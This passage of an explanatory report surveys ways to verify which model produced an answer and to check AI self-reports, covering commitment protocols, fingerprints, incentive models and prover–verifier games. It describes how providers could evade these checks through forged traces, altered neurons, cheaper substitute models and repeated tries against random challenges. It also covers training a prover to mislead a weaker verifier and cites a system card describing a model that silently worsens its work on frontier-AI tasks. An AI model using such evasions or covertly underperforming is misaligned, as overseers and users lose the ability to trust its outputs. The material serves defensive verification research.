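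The security argument assumes trace separation, which means that when two models' outputs for a query differ by at least some amount, their activation traces also differ by at least some amount, except with probability ε₁. If the path test has at most an ε₂ probability of accepting a trace that is this far off, a substituted model escapes detection with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂.

Unlike ordinary soundness, this bound covers only a developer that runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace. Nobody has proved trace separation for real networks, so Anchuri and colleagues tested it.

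### Tests on two networks

ResNet-18 is an image classifier with about 11 million weights. The researchers trained one copy to tell dogs from cats and another to tell dogs from squirrels, then ran both on 3,522 pictures of dogs and followed 50 random paths for each picture. At each neuron they calculated a separation value, the gap between the true activation and the one the committed weights give when fed the other model's activations. The smallest average separation along any of the 176,100 paths was 0.070. Two copies that learned the same cat-and-dog task from different dog pictures were at least 0.081 apart.

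The weights of the chat version of the language model Llama-2-7B differ by only about 5% from those of the base version it came from. Over 25 short texts, the average separation between the two versions rose from about 0.013 in the first of the model's 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last.

They also tried to forge traces. One attack on Llama-2-7B searched for activations that would fit the committed weights, using gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that normally trains a network. The separation never fell below 0.373 in about 3.5 million path evaluations. Another attack swapped the scores of the most and least likely next words and adjusted the activations to match, which reduced the separation to 0.031.

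The protection such gaps give depends on the tolerance for rounding. In a three-layer network, an attack that worked backwards from the output never passed at every layer when the tolerance was 0.001, but did so 73% of the time when it was 0.1.

The overseer also can't check the separation value, because it measures distance from the true activations, which the overseer doesn't have. The overseer can only test whether each committed activation follows from the committed ones before it, and a forged trace can pass nearly all of these tests while being far from the true one.

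For example, a developer could run the right model but raise one token's score at the end, so that the model seems to have chosen that token. Llama-2 chooses among 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a random path starts at the altered score with probability 1/32,000. The overseer could catch this by always starting from the chosen token, but the developer could instead alter one neuron in a hidden layer and calculate everything after it correctly. If the layer has 4,096 neurons, the usual width in Llama-2-7B, one path finds the alteration with probability 1/4,096, and the overseer would need about 2,840 paths for an even chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that this probability is at most 1/N for a layer of N neurons, and leave security against arbitrary cheating by language models as an open problem.

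### What the speed costs

Accepting weaker soundness makes proving much faster. The researchers ran their protocol and zkLLM, a 2024 system that proves a language model's whole calculation, on the same machine with Llama-2-7B. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof. With the researchers' protocol, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, about 67,000 times less, and each opening took a few microseconds. Checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. The protocol's proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with zkLLM's 183 kB, because it contains weights and activations.

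For the same reason, the protocol is not zero-knowledge. Anchuri and colleagues suggest giving a zero-knowledge proof that the values on the path satisfy the equations, instead of showing the values. They expect this to be much faster than proving the whole calculation, but they have not built it.

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a method in which the developer splits the calculation into chunks and commits to the values at every boundary. The developer then gives a full cryptographic proof for the chunks that contain the prompt and the answer, and for a random selection of the others. With Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong proved those two chunks and three of the other 161, so a single false chunk among those 161 had a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of being in the sample. This system isn't zero-knowledge either. Lim and Yong's company, TrueOpen, plans to use the method commercially.

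In both protocols, the random choice must come from outside the developer's control. The Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces the overseer's coin tosses with a hash, is safe only when a cheater would need infeasibly many tries. If a check misses a false trace 98% of the time, the developer's first try will probably succeed. Lim and Yong measured an attack of repeated tries on the small model GPT-2, and each new try took 12.5 milliseconds. They conclude that the developer must register exactly one commitment per request before the overseer, or a public source of randomness, supplies the challenge.

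Anchuri and colleagues also describe a method that finds errors by binary search, so catching one doesn't depend on which activations are sampled. Suppose two providers run the same committed model and disagree about the answer. A referee compares their traces at the halfway point, then keeps halving the section that contains the first disagreement until only one neuron is left. The referee then recalculates that neuron. A trace of a billion activations takes about 30 steps, and an honest provider always wins the dispute. The method needs a second provider with the weights, so it suits public models better than secret ones.

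### Fingerprints instead of proofs

Other methods compare a small fingerprint of the calculation with what the right model would produce. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer and compresses them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker then runs the model over the finished text, which can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, and compares the activations. In the paper's tests, this method caught every change of model or prompt and rejected no honest answer. However, a provider can still get a valid fingerprint by letting a cheaper model write the text and then running the right model over it once.

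Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues report in *DiFR* (2025) that TOPLOC's fixed threshold also misses small changes, such as storing the weights with fewer digits. In their method, the provider and the checker share the random numbers used to pick each token. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly, so the text is evidence of how the provider produced it.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) proposes logit fingerprinting, which hides a test inside the user's prompt. The user inserts three extra tokens at random places and arranges the calculation so that they don't affect the real prompt. Encryption or a similar method keeps the provider from seeing which tokens were added. The user then compares the model's scores, or logits, for those tokens with a stored list. Honest runs differed from each other by at most 10.9 in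 total, while a single step of extra training changed the scores by at least 471.

A provider could still skip some tokens in the hope that none of them are test tokens. Pal and colleagues therefore add a secret signal to every token, and the user checks that it comes through. This version took 22 seconds for one token of output with Llama-2-7B, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM.

These three methods require the checker to run the model or get reference values from someone who has run it. Logit fingerprinting keeps the user's prompt private, but not the weights. A developer with a secret model could use these methods only with an overseer it trusts with a copy.

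*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights secret. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, sends a few thousand requests, and reveals itself only after each answer arrives. The provider must then prove how far the scores behind that answer were from those of the committed model at full precision. The prototype does this calculation in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, instead of using a zero-knowledge proof. The enclave calculation is 400 to 900 times slower than normal use, but the provider runs it for so few requests that its total workload hardly changes.

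### When truthful reporting pays

A low chance of detection can deter false reports if the developer has a lot to lose. Suppose each round in good standing is worth v to the developer, for example in income from customers who insist on verified answers. A false report adds g to the developer's payoff in that round, and the overseer detects it with probability d. A detected developer loses its standing and gets nothing from then on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to the next round relative to this one.

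All future rounds in good standing are together worth δv + δ²v + δ³v + …, which equals δv/(1 − δ). A false report gains g and loses this amount with probability d. Honesty therefore pays if

g ≤ δdv/(1 − δ).

A developer that plans to cheat in every round, instead of once, faces exactly the same condition.

As a hypothetical example, let v = 1, g = 2 and δ = 0.95. The future is then worth 19, so d must be at least 2/19, or about 0.105. Suppose the developer gives 10,000 answers a round and secretly has a cheaper model write 1% of them. If the overseer checks each answer with probability 0.12%, or about 12 answers a round, and a check always exposes a swapped answer, it misses all 100 with probability 0.9988¹⁰⁰. This makes d about 0.113, which is just enough. A reply proved with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time, so 12 full proofs would add only about 8% to 11% to the developer's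 computing.

The path test works much better against some kinds of cheating than others. If it nearly always exposes a swapped model, 12 paths a round are enough here. If the developer alters one neuron in each of the 100 false answers, checking one path for each of the 10,000 answers gives a d of only 0.024, and the overseer would need five paths per answer. *TensorCommitments* (2026) gives a formula for similar checks on parts of a layer. If the overseer picks a faulty layer with probability p, and a share ρ of its entries is wrong, sampling k entries exposes the fault with probability at least p[1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ], which is tiny when ρ is tiny.

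Repetition helps only if the checks are independent. When each check has a 3/161 chance of catching a given kind of cheating, Lim and Yong calculate that 37 audits give a 50% chance of detection and 160 give 95%. They also found that proving twelve requests together was about 6.5 times faster than proving them separately, but the twelve then share one random sample and so count as one check.

The scale of the cheating matters too, because a developer can lose its standing only once. In the illustration, each swapped answer gains the developer 0.02. Swapping 100 answers isn't profitable, but cheating becomes profitable at about 225, and swapping all 10,000 gains 200, far more than the 19 the developer could lose. An overseer could prevent this by setting fines that grow with the number of false answers, or by checking early enough to stop the cheating within the round.

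Fines can also make up for weak checks. Lim and Yong give the condition apF > g, where a is the chance of an audit, p is the chance that the audit finds the fault, F is a fine the overseer can enforce, and g is the gain from cheating. If p is 3/161, F must exceed about 54 times the gain when the overseer audits every request, and about 537 times when it audits one in ten.

### Honest developers that fail

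Checks that tolerate no error would reject honest answers. Computers round the result of each calculation, and the order of the calculations depends on the chip and how busy it is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model ran 1,000 times on the same prompt, always picking the most likely token, and produced 80 different texts.

Suppose an honest developer fails with probability f in each round and, like a caught cheater, permanently loses its good standing when it fails. Good standing is then worth V = v/(1 − δ(1 − f)), counting the current round. Cheating raises the chance of losing it from f to d, so the developer does at least as well by being honest if g ≤ δ(d − f)V. In the illustration, an f of 1% lowers V from 20 to 16.8 and raises the required d from 0.105 to about 0.135. False alarms weaken the incentive because honesty no longer guarantees good standing, and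 because good standing is worth less when it won't last.

With 12 checks a round, a failure rate of 1% per check would make an honest developer fail in 11% of rounds, rather than 1%.

| Rule in the illustration | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| No false alarms, permanent loss of standing | 0.105 |
| 1% false alarms per round, permanent loss | 0.135 |
| 1% false alarms per round, suspension for 20 rounds | 0.194 |
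| 1% false alarms per check, 12 checks a round, permanent loss | 0.446 |

A suspension harms honest developers less but also deters less. Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this trade-off for cartels in 1984. Members of a cartel agree to produce little so that the price stays high, but they can't see each other's output. A low price might mean that someone cheated or that demand was weak. In their model, the firms start a price war whenever the price falls below a set level and return to the agreement after a fixed time. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so every price war is caused by weak demand, but the firms must still fight it because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

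An auditor can avoid some of this waste by waiting for several failures before rejecting a provider. Guo and colleagues estimate that an honest answer fails their test with probability below 1 in 100,000. If the auditor tests 3,000 answers a day and tolerates up to three failures, it rejects an honest provider on fewer than one day in ten million. They assume that a cheating provider deviates on at least 10% of requests and that the test exposes 1% of these deviations. The auditor then catches the cheating provider on about 35% of days, and the provider has about a 2 in a million chance of escaping for a whole month.

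The overseer can also demand a full proof after a failed low-compute check. An exact proof may require the developer to serve a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which removes the rounding differences but changes the model. Lim and Yong's whole-number version of the small model TinyLlama chose the same next token as the original only about 85% of the time.

### Who checks, and who hears about it

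So far the overseer has checked at a fixed rate, but checking costs money, and an overseer that is sure of a developer's honesty would rather not pay. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s as the inspection game, originally for arms control. Suppose a check costs the overseer 1 and an undetected false report costs it 20, while the developer gains 2 from a false report, minus a penalty of 19 if it is caught. If the overseer decides each time whether to check, then in equilibrium it checks with probability 2/19 and the developer lies with probability 1/20. A larger penalty would make the overseer check less often but wouldn't change how often the developer lies, because at that rate of lying a check is just worth its cost, and if the developer lied any less, the overseer would stop checking.

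Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector does better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. An overseer that commits to checking slightly more than 2/19 of the time makes honesty the better choice for the AI system. The overseer could make this commitment credible by using a public source of random numbers to choose when to check, so that anyone can see whether it skipped a check.

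A developer with many customers also faces many small overseers, and each sees only its own results. One customer may catch the developer cheating while the rest continue to trust it. Two 1998 papers, one by Olivier Compte and the other by Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, study repeated games in which players see different evidence. Cooperation in these games can break down because no player knows what the others have seen. Both papers show that public announcements can restore cooperation under certain conditions on the evidence. The players must have no reason to lie in these announcements, which is easier to arrange if a player's own reward doesn't depend on what it announces. That condition doesn't hold for a rival that gains customers when the developer loses its standing.

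If the developer signs its commitments and openings, anyone can verify a contradiction between an opened activation and the values that feed it, and a rival can't fake one. A developer that refuses to open anything leaves no such evidence, so customers would have to send their challenges through a public log.

In both papers, players can also save up their evidence and announce it together, because a large sample separates bad luck from cheating. Suppose an honest answer fails a check 1% of the time and a cheating developer swaps 1% of its answers. In 3,000 checks, an honest developer expects 30 failures and the cheating one about 60. A limit of 45 failures would reject the honest developer less than 1% of the time and catch the cheating one about 98% of the time. One overseer making 12 checks a round would need 250 rounds to reach 3,000, and with a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty that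 far off would not deter cheating. If 250 customers each make 12 checks and pool the results, they need only one round.

### What leaks over time

More checks give the overseer more evidence but can also reveal more of the developer's secrets. In the path protocol, each path reveals all the weights that feed one neuron in each layer. In a fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons, k random paths reveal, on average, a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/4,096)ᵏ of the weights. The same formula gives the probability that k paths find one altered neuron. So by the time an overseer has an even chance of finding the alteration, it has seen about half of the layer's weights. At 12 paths a round, that takes fewer than 240 rounds. The developer would need to add zero-knowledge proofs to keep its weights secret over a long series of checks.

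Standard zero-knowledge proofs can run one after another without revealing anything extra, but running them at the same time can be less safe. In the graph protocol from the first section, the simulator guesses one coin at a time. If 128 rounds run side by side, it must guess all 128 coins at once, which takes about 2¹²⁸ tries.

Oded Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk proved in the 1990s that if a protocol has only three messages and a negligible chance of error, no simulator that just runs and rewinds the verifier can work, unless a computer could check the statements efficiently without the prover. The usual argument for the parallel graph protocol's secrecy therefore fails, though this doesn't show that the protocol leaks anything.

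Some protocols leak secret information when a verifier runs two copies at once. For example, a prover might offer either to answer one hard question or to ask one, and reveal its secret to anyone who answers correctly. A verifier with one copy can't answer the question, but a verifier with two can take the question from one copy, get the answer from the other, and collect the secret. A developer that proves its answers to thousands of customers at the same time therefore needs a protocol designed for concurrent use. Non-interactive proofs avoid this attack because they involve no live questions, but their zero-knowledge guarantee must cover many proofs about the same secret.

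No proof can hide the information in the statement it proves. Suppose a developer is willing to prove whether its model's score on a dangerous skill is above any threshold the overseer names. The overseer asks about 50%, then 25% or 75%, halving the remaining range each time. After ten proofs, it knows the score to within a tenth of a percentage point, even though each proof revealed only a yes or a no. A developer can limit what the overseer learns by agreeing on the thresholds in advance.

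The model's answers also reveal information about its weights. A language model's last layer turns a hidden list of perhaps a few thousand numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens. The score lists therefore follow a pattern that depends on that layer, and someone who collects enough of them can work out the layer. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models this way, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20 in queries. Zero-knowledge proofs attached to the scores would not have stopped them, and would have confirmed that the scores were genuine.

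## Neural interactive proofs: an AI prover and a trained verifier

The spot checks in the previous section all compare an answer with a calculation that someone can repeat. Many claims an AI system makes about its own work have no such calculation. For example, a model might write a program and report that the program does what the customer asked for in plain English, but there is no formula for checking whether a program matches an English request.

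*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses a second neural network to check the AI system's self-report. The AI system is the prover. The verifier is a weaker network that the overseer trusts, and it questions the prover before accepting or rejecting the claim. The two networks learn the rules for checking by playing a game, so nobody writes them in advance.

### The prover–verifier game

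*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this game. Both networks see a problem whose right answer is yes or no. The prover sends a message, and the verifier then gives a probability p that the answer is yes. The prover's loss, the number its training reduces, is −log p whatever the right answer is. The verifier's loss is −log p if the right answer is yes and −log(1 − p) if it is no. If p is 0.9 and the right answer is yes, both losses are about 0.1. If the right answer is no, the prover's loss is still about 0.1, but the verifier's is about 2.3. Training therefore pushes both networks to raise p when the right answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover is still trained to raise p while the verifier is trained to lower it.

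Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players learn the problem. If the verifier knows the problem before it chooses a strategy, it can commit to the right answer and ignore the prover, so it never learns to check anything. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any pattern that links the prover's messages to the right answer, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. If both commit at once, a good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is the verifier ignoring the prover, because neither player can set up a protocol alone.

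These problems disappear if the verifier commits to a strategy before the prover chooses its own and before the problem instance is revealed. The equilibria are then exactly the complete and sound protocols. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy knowing that the other will give its best reply. The inspector in the previous section gained by committing to an inspection rate for a similar reason.

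In one experiment, the networks had to find the colour of a plus sign hidden in a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares. The verifier could look at only part of the grid, so the prover told it where to look. When the right answer was no, the prover learned to point to the patch that looked most like a yes. The researchers then froze the verifier and gave the prover more training, and separately used an optimiser to search for messages that the verifier would accept. The verifier's yes answers were still right every time against the retrained prover and 99% of the time against the optimised messages. For a verifier that had trained only with a helpful prover, none of the yes answers were right in either test.

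### Losses for the worst case

Hammond and Adam-Day extended the game to any number of provers and verifiers, which can exchange messages over many rounds. Their definition has four conditions:

- The verifier that gives the verdict has a lower loss exactly when it is right more often.
- The verifiers cannot solve the problem without useful messages from a prover.
- Every prover could solve the problem alone.
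- The provers and the verifiers do not always want the same outcome.

They also found that the original game's match between equilibria and proofs holds only for protocols with no soundness error. Such protocols cannot prove anything outside NP, the class of claims with quickly checkable witnesses. Interactive proofs that allow a small error can handle PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, which is believed to be much larger. In one of their examples where the match fails, the verifier accepts every true claim and accepts false ones with probability at most 5/8. This is a valid proof system, but it is not an equilibrium because the prover can lower its average loss by changing its messages.

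Their basic protocol, which they call nip, uses worst cases instead of averages. The verifier asks questions, the prover answers, and the verifier eventually gives a verdict. Let C be the highest probability, over all true claims, that the verifier rejects. Let S be the highest probability, over all false claims, that it accepts. The losses are

verifier's loss = C + S

prover's loss = C − S.

Both players score higher when the verifier accepts true claims. Their objectives conflict only over S, since a higher S raises the prover's score and lowers the verifier's.

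A proof system is valid in their sense if C + S is below 1 and the limit on S holds for every possible prover. A verifier that ignored the prover and accepted half of all claims at random would have C = S = 0.5, for a sum of 1. A valid system's verifier therefore only has to beat guessing in the worst case, but repeating the protocol can turn a small advantage into a large one. Suppose C is 0.1 and S is 0.6. If the overseer runs the protocol 100 times on the same claim and requires at least 75 acceptances, the probability of each kind of mistake falls below 1 in 500.

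The main theorem is that, for any problem that has a valid proof system, a prover and verifier form one if and only if they are an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. Once the verifier has committed, the prover's best reply raises S as far as any prover could, so a verifier that guards against that reply guards against every cheating prover. Some verifier can keep C + S below 1, so a verifier that minimises the sum must also keep it below 1.

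The theorem is weaker than it may sound because the equilibrium is only approximate. The proof sets the tolerance loosely enough that every valid system qualifies, even one where C + S is 0.99. The theorem turns the search for a proof system into a search for an equilibrium, but most of the difficulty remains in that search.

C and S cover all possible claims, but training uses a finite set of examples. Hammond and Adam-Day show that low average loss can be enough if the problem is sufficiently regular, for instance if similar claims always get similar verdicts. Alternatively, a third player can search for the claims on which the verifier does worst. Hammond and Adam-Day also prove that adding this player leaves the equilibria for the other two unchanged, but the third player must be able to find any possible claim.

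Having the verifier commit first is also hard to imitate in training, because the prover should adapt fully to each version of the verifier before the verifier changes again. One known method updates the prover faster and corrects the verifier's updates for the prover's likely response. The correction requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column for each of the prover's weights. For a prover with a billion weights, the matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries, so in practice researchers use cruder approximations.

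### Penalising what a simulator cannot reproduce

A prover's answers may reveal more than whether its claim is true. Hammond and Adam-Day mention the risks that someone could copy a model by questioning it and that one AI system could pick up private information or dangerous abilities from another. Their zero-knowledge protocol, zk-nip, implements the simulator from the formal definition of zero knowledge as another network in the game.

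1. The prover and the ordinary verifier play the basic game.
2. A second verifier questions the same prover and tries to get answers that nobody could have made up without the prover.
3. A simulator receives the problem and the right answer, but cannot contact the prover. It tries to produce transcripts that look like the second verifier's conversations.
4. For each problem, the training compares how likely each transcript is in the real conversations and in the imitations. The leakage D is half the sum of these differences, for the problem where that sum is largest.
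5. The second verifier gains when D rises and the simulator gains when it falls. The prover's loss includes D as a penalty.

D ranges from 0, when the imitations are perfect, to 1, when real and imitated transcripts never coincide. Someone given one transcript that is equally likely to be real or imitated can tell which it is with probability at most (1 + D)/2, which is 60% when D is 0.2.

Suppose the claim is that a large number is not prime, and the prover sends one of its factors as proof. The simulator is told that the number has factors but lacks the computing power to find them, so its imitations fail and D is close to 1. To avoid the penalty, the prover would have to find a proof that doesn't reveal a factor.

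A prover could also reduce D to zero by sending the same message every time, but this would prove nothing. The theory therefore has the prover minimise its ordinary loss first, and reduce leakage only among the strategies that achieve that minimum.

In this protocol's game, the ordinary verifier commits first and the prover second. If the problem has a valid proof system with leakage at most ε, the theorem guarantees that every approximate equilibrium of the game is such a system. It does not guarantee that every valid zero-knowledge system is an equilibrium, so a search for equilibria could miss some valid systems. The game is also stricter than the usual definition of zero knowledge, because it penalises leaks about false claims as well as true ones.

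In training, secrecy depends on how good the two extra networks are. If the second verifier asks poor questions, the measured leakage can be low even though a better verifier would learn a lot. If the simulator is poor, training penalizes the prover for revealing information that anyone could have worked out. The simulator in the graph protocol of the first section comes with a proof that it works against every efficient verifier, but nobody has such a proof for a trained simulator.

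### Two sets of experiments

Hammond and Adam-Day tested their protocols on graphs and computer programs. They compared the protocols with several earlier ones, including debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers.

| Protocol | How it works | Graphs | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| adp | The prover sends one message, as in Anil and colleagues' game | Yes | Yes |
| debate | Two provers argue for opposite verdicts | Yes | Yes |
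| mac | The verifier gets one message from a prover that may be helpful or misleading | No | Yes |
| nip | The verifier questions one prover | Yes | Yes |
| mnip | The verifier questions two provers that cannot communicate with each other | Yes | Yes |
| zk-nip | nip with a penalty for leakage | Yes | No |

The graph task was to decide whether two graphs are the same apart from the numbering of their points. The dataset had 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 points each, and the researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Each network passed information between points along the lines connecting them, one step per layer. The prover had five layers and the verifier had two, so the verifier could not distinguish some pairs of different graphs without help.

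With nip, the verifier learned to classify nearly all the valid cases correctly. The other three protocols tested brought no improvement. The researchers explain this by a simple strategy that suits nip, in which the verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for the matching point in the other. In adp the verifier can't ask questions, and with two provers the strategy is harder to learn. The task therefore favours nip, so the result doesn't show that nip is better in general. Interacting with the prover helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone but large enough to use the answers.

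In the zk-nip experiment, leakage tended to fall as the penalty rose. The researchers measured the average difference between real and imitated transcripts, whereas the theorem limits the difference for the worst problem. A low average could hide a few problems on which the prover reveals a lot.

The programs came from APPS, a collection of Python exercises with human-written solutions. The dataset had 4,877 exercises, each with one correct solution and one to which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had added a small bug. The median change was seven characters, and each buggy program failed at least one test. The provers were copies of the larger model GPT-4o, and the verifier was GPT-4o-mini. In the nip version, the prover's instructions were to argue for accepting the program whether or not it was correct. Both models went through eight rounds of expert iteration, a method that trains a model on whichever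 of its own attempts earned a reward.

Every protocol did at least modestly better than a verifier trained to judge programs without a prover. Accuracy rose most with nip and mnip, by about 11%. The researchers also ran each test ten times and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Most protocols reduced this count significantly, and mnip reduced it most.

Part of the 11% may come from a weak baseline. Both the lone verifier and the one in debate rejected too many programs, and expert iteration made this worse because it kept only the attempts in which the verifier was right. The researchers then replaced the verifier's verdict with the right answer in 80% of the training attempts, and gradually reduced that share to zero. With this change, the lone verifier became much more accurate on average. The average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed only slightly,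 rising for some and falling for others. The number of programs that the verifier always misjudged fell in every protocol, especially in debate.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024 and have since been replaced by much stronger models, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a small current model could check a large one.

### Soundness against provers that training never met

The graph protocol in the first section is sound against every possible prover. For a learned verifier, researchers can only report how often the provers they tried fooled it. If a verifier rejects all 1,000 false claims from one prover, researchers can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 0.3% of such claims from that prover. This bound doesn't cover other provers, one of which might use a phrase that fools the verifier every time.

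Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and then attacked it, which gives better evidence because the verifier faces provers it has not trained against. They still warn that the verifier may accept false proofs that are hard to find. Their messages were short lists of numbers, but in the programming task a message could be 150 words long. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰⁰ strings of that length. One prover's search covers a tiny part of this space, and a more capable prover may search better.

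The theorem would close this gap if training reached the equilibrium, but nothing guarantees that it does. In slides for a 2025 conference, Hammond and Adam-Day call reaching these equilibria challenging and say that training algorithms still need to improve a lot. Their experiments used simpler training methods than their theory recommends. They warn that the work should not be taken as a guarantee of safety, and that it involves training a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill that might also work on people.

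Repeated reporting makes the gap more serious because each verdict gives the prover, or the developer that trains it, another example of what the verifier accepts. A developer that obtained the verifier's weights could search for a convincing false message in private and submit only the successful one. The overseer would therefore need to keep the weights secret and retrain the network often. An overseer can publish the verifier of an ordinary proof system because soundness holds even against provers that know exactly how it works.

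Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help either, because a verifier that doesn't understand the subject may miss the same error every time. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which uses a language model as the verifier, describes the ideal case, in which each round makes a false claim less likely to survive, as in the graph protocol. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the answers the verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected, which the paper attributes to the verifier's lack of knowledge in these subjects. An overseer is most likely to need help with questions like these.

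*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the same framework to a person who reviews an AI system's answer and may make mistakes. It points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, which neither people nor trained networks do.

### Accuracy and checkability

Training a model to give answers that a weaker network can check may make the answers less accurate. In a 2024 experiment, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues found that a model trained in a prover–verifier game solved 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, while a model trained only to be right solved 80%. They called the difference a "legibility tax".

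*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this loss by dividing the prover's work between two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, but must keep the solver's answer. During training, the translator sometimes plays a "sneaky" role, in which it tries to write a convincing argument for a wrong answer. In this role it is given the right answer so that it can avoid arguing for it. Kim and Lee prove that the equilibria in which the verifier commits first are exactly those in which the translator keeps the solver's answer and the checking is complete and sound.

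They used two older models, Llama-2-7B for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time and the solver with the translator 56.9%. A single prover trained in their version of the earlier game was right 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee note that this prover wrote its proof without being able to reason first, which may explain some of the difference.

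In the second round of training, the sneaky translator took longer to find arguments that fooled the verifier, a sign that the verifier had become more robust, but this evidence comes from only one opponent. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people find the translated solutions easier to check.

For self-reports, dividing the work could let a developer add a translator to an existing model without retraining the model and changing its answers. When the model is wrong, a faithful translator will present the wrong answer as convincingly as it can, so the overseer depends entirely on the verifier to catch the mistake.

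### Models that prove their answers to a fixed verifier

An overseer can avoid the soundness gap by using a fixed algorithm as the verifier and training only the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call a prover trained this way a self-proving model. The model answers a question and then responds to questions about its answer from the verifier, V. A person writes V and proves that, for every question and every wrong answer to it, V accepts with probability at most s, no matter which prover it interacts with.

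Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that its answer is correct. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. The model can prove this by also sending −1 and 3. V checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must divide the left side of this equation, so it must divide 6 and can't be larger than 6. No prover, however capable, can make V accept a wrong answer, so s is zero.

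Training affects only how often the model succeeds. A model is β-self-proving if V accepts its answers with probability at least β on questions drawn from a given source. Such a model is right at least β − s of the time. More usefully, if any single answer is wrong, V will almost certainly reject it. By contrast, a student can't tell from a model's 90% score on an algebra test whether its answer to their own question is right. A self-proving model will sometimes fail to prove a right answer, so a rejection doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

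Amit and colleagues describe two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations that V has accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own conversations, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. The second method needs no examples of good proofs, but it can't start from a model that V never accepts, so the researchers suggest beginning with transcript learning. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that transcript learning produces a self-proving model. One assumption is roughly that training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, which may not hold for real networks. According to Paper Notes' summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, V accepted 96% of the model's answers in the divisor task when the training transcripts included intermediate steps.

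Amit and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, is a version of the second method. Many of its checkers compare an answer with a stored solution. This works for training but provides no proof for a new question, which has no stored solution.

Fixed verifiers can also check much longer exchanges. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes protocols for AI agents in which the prover sends polynomials and the verifier tests each one at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points. If the verifier picks from more than 10¹⁸ possible points, a false polynomial has almost no chance of agreeing with the true one. Even with 990 rounds, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below 2⁻⁴⁹, or about 1 in 560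 trillion, while an honest prover always passes. Showing that a learned verifier has an error rate this low would take an impractical number of tests, even against a single prover.

The guarantee against unknown provers requires someone to define a right answer precisely enough to write V. This is possible for divisors and for theorems in a proof-checking language such as Lean. It isn't possible for "the program does what the customer asked for" until someone turns the request into a formal specification, which may leave out something the customer wanted. A learned verifier can work directly from the English request, but the overseer loses the guarantee.

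A fixed verifier also works well with the zero-knowledge methods of the first section. If the proof is a single message, the developer can prove that it knows a message that V accepts, without revealing the message. With a learned verifier, hiding the message would remove a safeguard. A developer that had found one message that fools the network could prove that it knows an accepted message, and the overseer could not inspect the message to notice the trick.

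## FlashProve: proving which model gave an answer

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, uses a fixed verifier to check which weights produced an answer. A fixed verifier can do this because the check depends only on an exact calculation.

Without such proofs, outsiders can struggle to tell which model answered them. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* describes how Anthropic's own apps automatically sent some prompts meant for Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code, a coding tool that some evaluators used, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so those evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested.

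Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a harder case from Fable's system card, which says that the model's work would silently get worse if a classifier detected that someone was using it to develop frontier language models. Forethought argues that developers should guarantee what happens when a model answers, not only what they trained it to do. A proof with each answer would reveal a switch to other weights. It would also reveal a hidden instruction, because the verifier checks the answer against a prompt the user knows. It would not reveal that a model had learned in training to do worse work on certain topics, because the committed weights would themselves produce the worse answer.

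### From commitment to check

FlashProve works in five steps.

1. The developer encodes the weights, hashes the encoded data and publishes the result as a commitment. This takes about 39 minutes for a model with 400 billion parameters.
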